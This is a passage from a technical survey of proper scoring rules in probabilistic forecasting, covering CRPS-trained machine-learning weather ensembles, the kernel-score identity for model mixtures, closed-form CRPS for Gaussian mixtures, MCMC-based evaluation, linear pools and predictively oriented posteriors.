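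Each member starts from the same state of the atmosphere but receives different random noise, which the 229-million-parameter network turns into differences between the forecasts. The network forecasts six hours at a time, and later in training it runs on its own output for up to 72 hours. The target is a single reconstruction of the weather that occurred, so training does not require knowing the true distribution. A version with a grid of about 1 degree trained with four members per step for about four days on 64 graphics processors. The 0.25-degree version was limited to two members and took about seven days on 128 processors.

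Earlier models of this kind minimized the squared error of a single forecast. The mean of the possible outcomes minimizes the expected squared error, so their maps became blurrier at longer lead times. The CRPS-trained model's ensemble members stay as detailed on day 10 as on day 1. Over about the first two weeks, the ensemble beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times.

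A CRPS loss computed separately for each place and variable does not measure correlations between them, so realistic maps must come from how the network spreads the noise or from an extra term in the loss. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) tests a version of AIFS-CRPS whose loss also accounts for spatial scale, again using the almost fair CRPS with α = 0.95. *Vernier* (2026), a model for surface weather at scales below one kilometre, adds a spectral term to a fair CRPS on two members. In one of its two designs, a single vector of 64 random numbers shifts the forecast in the same way across a whole region, so neighbouring places vary together.

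Training with two ensemble members per step is now common. *U-Cast* (2026) describes a model trained first on the absolute error of a single forecast, then on the fair CRPS with two members. The absolute error equals the CRPS of a point forecast, so the switch does not change the objective abruptly. Each step in the second stage takes twice as much compute, but the stage uses only 15% of the training budget.

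### Results from 2026

*Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) shows how little compute this kind of training now needs. The system has three networks of 68.9 million parameters each, and their only source of randomness is *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network. Cheon first trained them in the ordinary way on single forecasts, then with the fair CRPS on two members. All of this took 2.7 days on one older GPU. Each network supplies 17 members, and a 15-day forecast with all 51 members takes 69 seconds.

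On weather from 2022, Sonny-ENS had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 96% of 570 combinations of variable and lead time. The table gives its average results for days 1 to 10. Google DeepMind developed both GenCast, a diffusion model, and FGN, which is trained on a proper score. NeuralGCM combines a physical simulation of the atmosphere with learned components.

| Compared with | Test year | System with the lower CRPS | Difference |
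|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 2022 | Sonny-ENS | 8.3% |
| GenCast, operational version | 2022 | Sonny-ENS | 2.2% |
| FGN | 2022 | FGN | 6.3% |
| NeuralGCM ensemble | 2020 | Sonny-ENS | 2.4% |
| GenCast, started from ERA5 | 2020 | GenCast | 2.8% |

The ensembles' different sizes cannot explain these gaps. For a well-calibrated system, the plug-in score is 2.0% too high with 50 members and 1.6% too high with FGN's 64. The starting point matters more. Sonny-ENS starts from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that also serves as the truth in the test, while the 2022 competitors start from the analyses available in real time. When Cheon started Sonny-ENS from such an analysis, its CRPS rose by 8.8–13.9% on the first day and by less than 1.5% after day 10. Its lead in the first days therefore comes partly from its starting point.

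*Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (Choi and Hong, 2026) presents Astra, a model that beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 98% of 570 combinations and was about as good as GenCast with 9.8% of its training compute. Astra's loss applies the CRPS to the internal representations that a frozen copy of the model computes from the forecast and from the actual weather. This scores v(x) instead of x, with a very elaborate function v, and the score stays proper because v is the same for all forecasts.

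In October 2026 a panel of experts approved China's Fengqing ensemble for operational use. *“风清”AI全球短中期集合天气预报系统，过审！* (赵, 2026) reports that Fengqing beat both ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and AIFS-CRPS on some scores in tests on data from January 2025 to August 2026. Google released its newest model in September. *WeatherNext 3* reports that the model makes hourly forecasts, with surface variables on a 0.1-degree grid, and has the best medium-range skill so far.

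ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announces experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead from a model trained with the same probabilistic method as ECMWF's operational AI ensemble. The model takes steps of 24 hours instead of six, so errors have fewer chances to build up. It matches the probabilistic skill of the physics-based ensemble from week 2 to week 6 and has much smaller systematic errors. The events that make such forecasts possible happen only a few times a year, so ECMWF kept the five years from 2007 to 2011 out of the training data for testing.

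### Other models that learn from samples

*Engression*, the method behind the plant-species forecasts described earlier, trains on the energy score of two draws per observation. Using only two members is less of a problem for vectors than for single numbers, because the fair energy score of a pair is zero only if the outcome lies on the line segment between them. Shen and colleagues show that any kernel score, including one with a Gaussian kernel, can replace the energy score. When the outcomes are binary, such as "present" or "absent", a small change in the network usually changes no draw, so the loss has a slope of zero and gives no direction for improvement. Shen and colleagues therefore add random noise before the final yes-or-no step and average over it, which makes the expected loss smooth but the estimated slopes noisy. A correction for binary outcomes cut the variance of these slopes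 by a factor of about 100 on the species data.

*Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Bach, Baptista and colleagues, 2026) applies the energy score to *filtering*, which means tracking a hidden state from noisy measurements. A network moves all members of an ensemble whenever a new measurement arrives, and it is trained on simulated histories in which the true state is known. In one test, the measurement could not distinguish between two possible states, so the correct distribution had two peaks. The network, trained with 30 members, found both peaks when run with 10, 30 or 100. Four standard filters missed them with 300 or more members, as did the same network trained on the error of its mean instead.

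Bach and colleagues use the plug-in version of the energy score, although they point out that it is biased for independent draws. The members in their filter are not independent, because each one's new position depends on all the others, so the network can learn to arrange them as a group. Minimizing the plug-in score then moves the members towards the set of equally weighted points that best represents the correct distribution. For a single number, these points are quantiles at evenly spaced probability levels.

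## When can the score of an average of models be computed exactly?

A predictive mixture P_Q averages the distributions P_θ with weights Q. In Bayesian prediction, Q is the posterior distribution of the parameter θ, and in forecast combination it is the set of weights given to the forecasters. Drawing θ from Q and then an outcome from P_θ gives a draw from the mixture. The *predictive score* S(P_Q,y) is the score of the mixture itself when the outcome is y.

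Averaging the models' separate scores gives E S(P_θ,y), which differs from the score of the averaged model and is a poor way to judge a forecaster. Its expected value is linear in Q, so a forecaster does best by giving all the weight to the model with the best expected score, however uncertain they are about the choice. The observation term has the same problem when used without a self term.

### The score of the average and the average of the scores

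Suppose two forecasters give rain probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and it rains. Their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. The equally weighted mixture forecasts 0.4 and scores 0.36. If it stays dry, the average is 0.20 and the mixture scores 0.16. The mixture is better by 0.04 either way.

The same holds for every kernel score. Write K_θ(y) = E k(X_θ,y) for the embedding of model θ, and K_θθ' for the average similarity between a draw from model θ and an independent draw from model θ'. Let θ and θ' be independent draws from Q. Two independent outcomes from the mixture come from two independently drawn models, so

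S(P_Q,y) = E K_θθ' − 2 E K_θ(y) + k(y,y).

Within a single model, both outcomes come from the same θ, so

E S(P_θ,y) = E K_θθ − 2 E K_θ(y) + k(y,y).

Both terms that contain y are the same in the two lines and cancel when we subtract. What remains is E K_θθ − E K_θθ'. Because θ and θ' have the same distribution, this equals ½ E [K_θθ + K_θ'θ' − 2K_θθ'], and the bracket is the squared MMD between the two models. Hence

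S(P_Q,y) = E S(P_θ,y) − ½ E MMD²(P_θ,P_θ').

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) prove this identity in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*. Their proof omits the terms in y from both scores, which is harmless because they cancel.

For example, suppose Q gives probability ½ each to N(−1,1) and N(1,1), the kernel is Gaussian with bandwidth 1, and the outcome is 0. Each model has K_θθ = 1/√3 = 0.5774 and K_θ(0) = exp(−1/4)/√2 = 0.5507, so each scores 0.5774 − 1.1014 + 1 = 0.4760. The similarity between the two models is exp(−2/3)/√3 = 0.2964, so the squared distance between them is 2(0.5774 − 0.2964) = 0.5619. Two independent draws of θ pick different models half of the time, so the average squared distance is 0.2809 and the correction is half of that, 0.1405. The predictive score is 0.4760 − 0.1405 = 0.3355.

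The correction does not depend on the outcome, so an evaluator can compute it before the outcome is known. Averaging models also improves the logarithmic score, but by an amount that depends on the outcome. The table shows the average score of the two models minus the score of their mixture.

| Outcome | Gaussian MMD score, l = 1 | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.140 | 0.243 | 0 |
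| 1 | 0.140 | 0.243 | 0.434 |
| 5 | 0.140 | 0.243 | 4.307 |

At 0 both models have the same density, so averaging them doesn't change the logarithmic score. At 5 the model that came closer improves the mixture's score.

### Two parameter draws are enough

Often Q is a posterior that a computer can only sample from. The predictive score is then the expected value of

L(θ,θ',y) = K_θθ' − K_θ(y) − K_θ'(y) + k(y,y),

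so two independent draws of the parameter give an unbiased estimate, provided that the three terms have closed forms for any given pair of models. In the example with y = 1, the estimate is 1.057 if both draws pick N(−1,1), 0.163 if both pick N(1,1) and 0.329 if they differ. Weighted by their probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½, these values average 0.470, which is the exact predictive score.

The same procedure fails for the logarithmic score. Averaging the two densities at y = 1 and taking minus the logarithm gives an expected value of 1.70, but the exact score is 1.49. No cleverer use of the draws can repair this for every Q. If the weight on N(1,1) is q, the expected value of any estimate based on n draws is a polynomial in q of degree at most n. The exact score is −log(qa + (1 − q)b), where a and b are the two densities at y, and it is not a polynomial. More draws reduce the bias, but no fixed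 number removes it. Shen, Knoblauch and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Centric Uncertainty Quantification via MMD*, name this bias as a reason to base their method on the MMD. (The Shen behind engression is a different person.)

### Mixtures with an exact score

If Q has finitely many values, the expectations over θ are finite sums, and the score is exact whenever every pairwise term K_θθ' and every K_θ(y) is. Normal models are the main case. For weights wᵢ and components N(μᵢ,σᵢ²), a Gaussian kernel gives

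K_P(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ √(l²/(l² + σᵢ²)) exp(−(y − μᵢ)²/(2(l² + σᵢ²))),

K_PP = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ √(l²/(l² + σᵢ² + σⱼ²)) exp(−(μᵢ − μⱼ)²/(2(l² + σᵢ² + σⱼ²))).

The second formula needs no new integral, because the difference between draws from components i and j is normal with mean μᵢ − μⱼ and variance σᵢ² + σⱼ². The pairwise term is therefore the embedding of N(μᵢ, σᵢ² + σⱼ²) at the point μⱼ. This extends the variance-doubling rule from single normals to mixtures, and it works for every translation-invariant kernel whose embedding has a closed form for normal forecasts. For vectors, covariance matrices replace the variances, and determinants replace the products under the square roots.

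The CRPS works the same way with distances. The mean absolute value of a normal variable with mean m and variance s² is

A(m,s²) = m(2Φ(m/s) − 1) + 2s φ(m/s),

and therefore

CRPS = Σᵢ wᵢ A(y − μᵢ, σᵢ²) − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ A(μᵢ − μⱼ, σᵢ² + σⱼ²).

Grimit and colleagues published this formula in 2006. In the example with y = 0, the first sum is 1.167 and the second part is 0.807, so the CRPS is 0.359. Kneissl and colleagues print the last term of A with φ(m/s²) instead of φ(m/s), which would give 0.292. The two versions agree when s² = 1, but even if every component has variance 1, the second part uses s² = 2 because it adds the variances of two components.

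The double sum has K(K + 1)/2 distinct pairs for K components. For an average of five neural networks that each output a normal distribution, that is 15 terms. For a mixture of 10,000 posterior draws, it is about 50 million, so it is quicker to integrate the squared gap between the distribution functions numerically. With 200 thresholds, this takes two million evaluations of Φ. The frequency formula reduces the work for the MMD score in the same way.

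A continuous Q also allows an exact score if the mixture belongs to a known family. When a normal model has known variance σ² and its unknown mean has the posterior N(m, s²), the mixture is N(m, σ² + s²), so the formulas for normal forecasts apply. A Poisson model with a gamma posterior for its mean gives a negative binomial mixture, whose CRPS is in the table of closed forms. With the usual conjugate prior for an unknown variance, the mixture is a Student's t distribution, which has a closed-form CRPS but no closed-form Gaussian MMD score. For the MMD score, the evaluator can average √(l²/(l² + V + V')) over two independent draws V and V' of the variance, which is a smooth integral over two variables.

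### Parameter draws or simulated outcomes

Most Bayesian models are not conjugate, and statisticians fit them by *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC). MCMC produces a long sequence of parameter values, each depending on the one before, whose long-run distribution is the posterior. The evaluator can then either average the distributions P_θ over the m parameter draws, or simulate one outcome from each P_θ and score the m outcomes as an ensemble.

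The identity shows how much simulating outcomes worsens the expected score. Suppose the m draws of θ are independent, and write c for the correction ½ E MMD²(P_θ,P_θ'). The expected score of the mixture of the m models is then c/m above that of the exact predictive. For an ensemble of m simulated outcomes, the excess is ½ E h(X,X')/m, whose numerator is c plus the average self term of the separate models. For the CRPS in the running example, the two numerators are 0.243 and 0.807. Their ratio is usually much larger, because posteriors tend to be narrow. If the model is N(θ,1) and the posterior standard deviation of θ is 0.1, the numerators are 0.0028 and 0.567, so it takes about 200 simulated outcomes to match the expected score from one parameter draw.

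Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, compared the options in a simulation. Each parameter draw was the standard deviation of a normal forecast centred on zero, and consecutive draws were correlated, as in real MCMC output. The exact predictive distribution was a scaled Student's t with 14 degrees of freedom, so they could measure how far each approximation was from it. Over 1,000 repetitions, a mixture of 150 parameter draws had a lower median CRPS divergence than a smooth density fitted to 20,000 simulated outcomes. Under the logarithmic score, 50 parameter draws were enough. By the formula above, one parameter draw in this design is worth about 105 simulated outcomes if the draws are independent, which is the same order of magnitude as the ratio of 20,000 to 150.

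They also proved that, under the CRPS, both the mixture of models and the plain ensemble converge to the exact predictive distribution if that distribution has a finite mean and the MCMC sequence behaves as expected in the long run. Under the logarithmic score, their proof for the mixture requires outcomes to lie in a bounded interval, and their proof for smoothed outcomes requires further conditions that are hard to check. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the simulated outcomes does not converge to the exact distribution under either score unless the exact distribution is normal.

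With real data the exact distribution is unknown, so Krüger and colleagues measured how much the average score changed between runs of the same algorithm. They made 74 forecasts of quarterly US GDP growth from 1996 to 2014, using a model whose volatility switches between two states. They ran 16 MCMC chains that differed only in their random seeds. For both scores and at every sample size, the average score varied least between chains when they used the mixture of parameter draws.

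Krüger and colleagues recommend the mixture whenever the conditional distributions have a known formula, and simulated outcomes only when they don't, for example when the quantity of interest is a complicated function of several model outputs. Krüger and colleagues see little use for fair estimators here, because MCMC samples contain thousands of draws and the draws are dependent. Thinning the sample, for example by keeping every tenth draw, makes sense only when the evaluator wants a short list of parameter draws, perhaps because 50 million pairs are too many to compute.

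### Pools of forecasters

A weighted average of forecasters' distributions is a *linear pool*. Because the correction is never negative, a pool's kernel score is at least as good as the weighted average of its members' scores, for every outcome and every choice of weights. The pool may still score worse than its best member. *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* proves the inequality from the convexity of squared distances and leaves open how the choice of kernel affects the size of the gain from pooling.

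The gain measures how much the members disagree. With weights wᵢ it equals

D = Σ_{i<j} wᵢ wⱼ MMD²(Pᵢ,Pⱼ).

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* proposes D as a measure of disagreement, with economic forecasts in mind. Economists have long used the spread of point forecasts for this purpose, and D extends the idea to whole distributions, including joint forecasts of several quantities. D is also one part of the pool's own uncertainty, meaning the pool's expected score when outcomes follow the pool. The other part is the average of the members' uncertainties, each defined in the same way. In the running example, the pool's expected CRPS of 0.807 consists of 0.564 for the spread within each model and 0.243 for the disagreement between them.

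The pool also minimizes the average divergence from its members, for the same reason that the mean minimizes the average squared distance to a set of points. Under the logarithmic score, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the minimizer is either the linear pool or a normalized geometric average of the members' densities, depending on the order of the arguments.

The identity also makes it easy to choose the weights. For two forecasters with average past scores s₁ and s₂, and an average squared distance d between their forecasts, a pool with weight w on the first has the average score

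w s₁ + (1 − w) s₂ − w(1 − w) d.

This is lowest at w = ½ + (s₂ − s₁)/(2d), or at the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula falls outside that range. Suppose the average CRPS values are 1.00 °C and 1.10 °C and d is 0.20 °C. The best weight on the better forecaster is then 0.75, and the pool scores 0.9875 °C, better than either forecaster alone. Equal weights score 1.00 °C. The worse forecaster gets zero weight only if their average score is worse by d or more.

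With more forecasters, let A_jl be the average over past cases of E k(X_j,X_l), where X_j and X_l are independent draws from forecasts j and l, and let c_j be minus the average of forecast j's embedding at the outcome. The task is to minimize

wᵀAw + 2cᵀw, with all weights non-negative and adding up to 1.

*Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* shows that this is a convex quadratic programme, so every local minimum is global and standard software solves it quickly. The past data enter only through A and c, so the size of the problem does not grow with the number of cases. A and c can be computed exactly for ensembles, where their entries are finite sums, and for any forecasts whose pairwise terms have a closed form. The logarithmic score has no such fixed-size summary, so each trial set of weights requires another pass through the data.

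Equal weights are optimal exactly when the average past score minus the average squared distance from the members of the pool is the same for every forecaster. So a mediocre forecaster can deserve as much weight as a good one if it is different enough from the others.

A linear pool of well-calibrated forecasters is underconfident, and the more they disagree, the more underconfident it is. Suppose the outcome is A + B, where A and B are independent draws from N(0,1). One forecaster knows A and forecasts N(A,1), and the other knows B and forecasts N(B,1). Each is calibrated, with an expected CRPS of 0.564. The equally weighted pool improves this to 0.447, but its variance averages 1.5, while the mean squared error of its mean is only 0.5. Averaging the two forecasters' quantiles instead of their probabilities gives a normal distribution with mean (A + B)/2 and variance 1, whose expected CRPS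 is 0.413. So even a linear pool with optimal weights may not be the best way to combine the forecasts.

For ensemble forecasts, *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* gives separate weights to each forecaster's lowest member, second-lowest member and so on. The weights can then correct the spread of the combined forecast as well as set how much each forecaster counts, and finding them is still a quadratic programme. On operational wind speed forecasts, this method was 10–18% more accurate than a linear pool with optimized weights and 20–30% more accurate than one with equal weights.

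### Posteriors that minimise the predictive score

A pool chooses weights for a few given forecasts. The same idea can replace the Bayesian posterior, which is a set of weights over all values of θ. Bayes' rule itself solves a minimization problem. For past outcomes y₁, …, y_n, the posterior is the Q that minimizes the sum of two terms. The first is the average over θ of the total logarithmic score of P_θ on the data, and the second is KL(Q,Π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the prior Π. Replacing the logarithmic score by another proper score S, with a learning rate λ, gives a *Gibbs posterior*, which minimizes

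(λ/n) Σᵢ E S(P_θ,yᵢ) + KL(Q,Π).

This objective contains the average score, and it has the fault described at the beginning. As data accumulate, Q concentrates on the single best model, even if every model is wrong. The *predictively oriented posterior* of McLatchie and colleagues minimizes the predictive score instead:

(λ/n) Σᵢ S(P_Q,yᵢ) + KL(Q,Π).

For a kernel score, the second objective equals the first minus (λ/2) E MMD²(P_θ,P_θ'), a term that rewards disagreement between models.

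Suppose the outcomes follow ½N(−1,1) + ½N(1,1), while the analyst's models are N(θ,1). Under the Gaussian MMD score with bandwidth 1, the best single model is N(0,1), with a divergence of 0.037 from the truth. The models N(−1,1) and N(1,1) each have a divergence of 0.140, so the Gibbs posterior moves away from them towards θ = 0. If Q gives each of these two models probability ½, the credit of 0.140 cancels their average divergence. The divergence of Q's mixture is therefore zero, and the predictively oriented posterior moves towards this Q.

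Shen and colleagues proposed the MMD version earlier, for deterministic models such as systems of differential equations. They minimize ½ MMD²(P_n,P_Q) + λ' KL(Q,Π), where P_n gives equal weight to the observed outcomes. The average score of P_Q on the data equals MMD²(P_n,P_Q) plus a term that does not involve Q, so the two proposals coincide when λ' = 1/(2λ). Without the Kullback–Leibler term, Q would concentrate on finitely many values of θ, each of which fits one observation well. Shen and colleagues report that ordinary and Gibbs posteriors for a simplified model of cell signalling became overconfident about the effect of a drug, because more data removed the uncertainty about θ but not the error in the model.

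McLatchie and colleagues give a guarantee for independent outcomes and λ of order √n, up to logarithmic factors. The expected divergence of P_Q from the truth is then at most

min over Q of [D(P_Q,P₀) + KL(Q,Π)/λ] + C log n/√n,

where P₀ is the true distribution, D the divergence of the score and C an unspecified constant. If some average of models beats every single model, the predictively oriented posterior has a strictly better expected divergence than the Gibbs posterior once n is large enough. If one of the models is correct, it can be worse by at most an amount of order log n/√n. The identity is useful in the proof, because an average over pairs of parameters is easier to control than a general function of Q. For the logarithmic score the proof requires a stronger condition.

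The guarantee concerns large samples. In the example, the amount that matters is 0.037, and even with C = 1 the last term falls below that only at about 100,000 outcomes. The same choice of λ also slows learning when a model is correct, because estimates then approach the true parameter at a rate of n^(−1/4) instead of the usual n^(−1/2). McLatchie and colleagues attribute the slower rate to λ, not to the new objective.

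The experiments are more informative about ordinary sample sizes. In one experiment with the MMD score, McLatchie and colleagues drew 1,000 outcomes from each of four distributions and fitted the models N(θ,1). When the truth was N(0,1), the Gibbs and predictively oriented posteriors gave similar forecasts. For a two-peaked mixture, a mixture with more peaks and a heavy-tailed t distribution, only the predictively oriented forecasts followed the shape of the data. In another experiment, they fitted a linear regression to 500 observations in which one coefficient was 2 or −2 at random. The Gibbs posterior concentrated on a single value, while the predictively oriented posterior captured the uncertainty about the coefficient and predicted 1,000 new observations better under the logarithmic score, the MMD score and the CRPS. They estimated the MMD terms in the regression from 32 simulated outcomes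 per model, but with a Gaussian kernel and normal noise they could have computed all of these terms exactly using the closed forms above.

Extra peaks in such a posterior may not correspond to distinct groups in the data. McLatchie and colleagues modelled the chance of making a putt as a logistic function of distance, using 5,988 putts by professional golfers. The posterior for the slope had two peaks, and they suggest that there may be two groups of golfers. But for a putt that either succeeds or fails, the predictive score depends on Q only through the average probability of success at that distance. Two groups of golfers and a single group whose success follows a different curve can therefore fit equally well. The posterior for their Boston house-price data also has a second peak, and the recorded prices bunch up near $50,000 because the survey capped them there.

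### Computing such a posterior

The predictively oriented posterior has no explicit density, and there is no simple rule for updating it when a new outcome arrives. McLatchie and colleagues extend the method that Shen and colleagues used, which moves p parameter values, or *particles*, simultaneously. For a kernel score, particle j follows

dθ_j = −[(2λ/(p − 1)) Σ_{m≠j} (1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(θ_j,θ_m,yᵢ) − ∇ log π(θ_j)] dt + √2 dB_j,

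where L is the two-draw estimate from above, the gradients are with respect to θ_j, π is the prior density and B_j is random noise. One part of ∇L pulls the particle towards parameters that fit the data, and another pushes it away from particles that make similar predictions. The prior pulls it back, and the noise keeps the particles from settling on single points. (McLatchie and colleagues print the equation without the factor 2, which has the same effect as halving λ. The factor ½ in the objective of Shen and colleagues cancels it.)

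The method's output is a finite mixture, so for normal models its predictive score is an exact double sum. The sum can be long because the method pools the particles from all steps after an initial period. With 32 particles and 2,000 pooled steps, the mixture has 64,000 components and about two billion pairs, so numerical integration over one variable is more practical.

McLatchie and colleagues call computation perhaps the most pressing concern. Simple implementations are infeasible for models with many parameters, and the user must choose the number of particles, the step size and λ. In a test with 500 observations and between 2 and 64 particles, more particles and smaller steps improved every measure, but they also make the computation longer. For a related family of methods, theory suggests that the number of particles may have to grow polynomially or even exponentially with the number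 of parameters. McLatchie and colleagues needed far fewer in their own runs, which used a recent rule that adjusts the step size automatically, but the proof behind that rule does not cover these posteriors.
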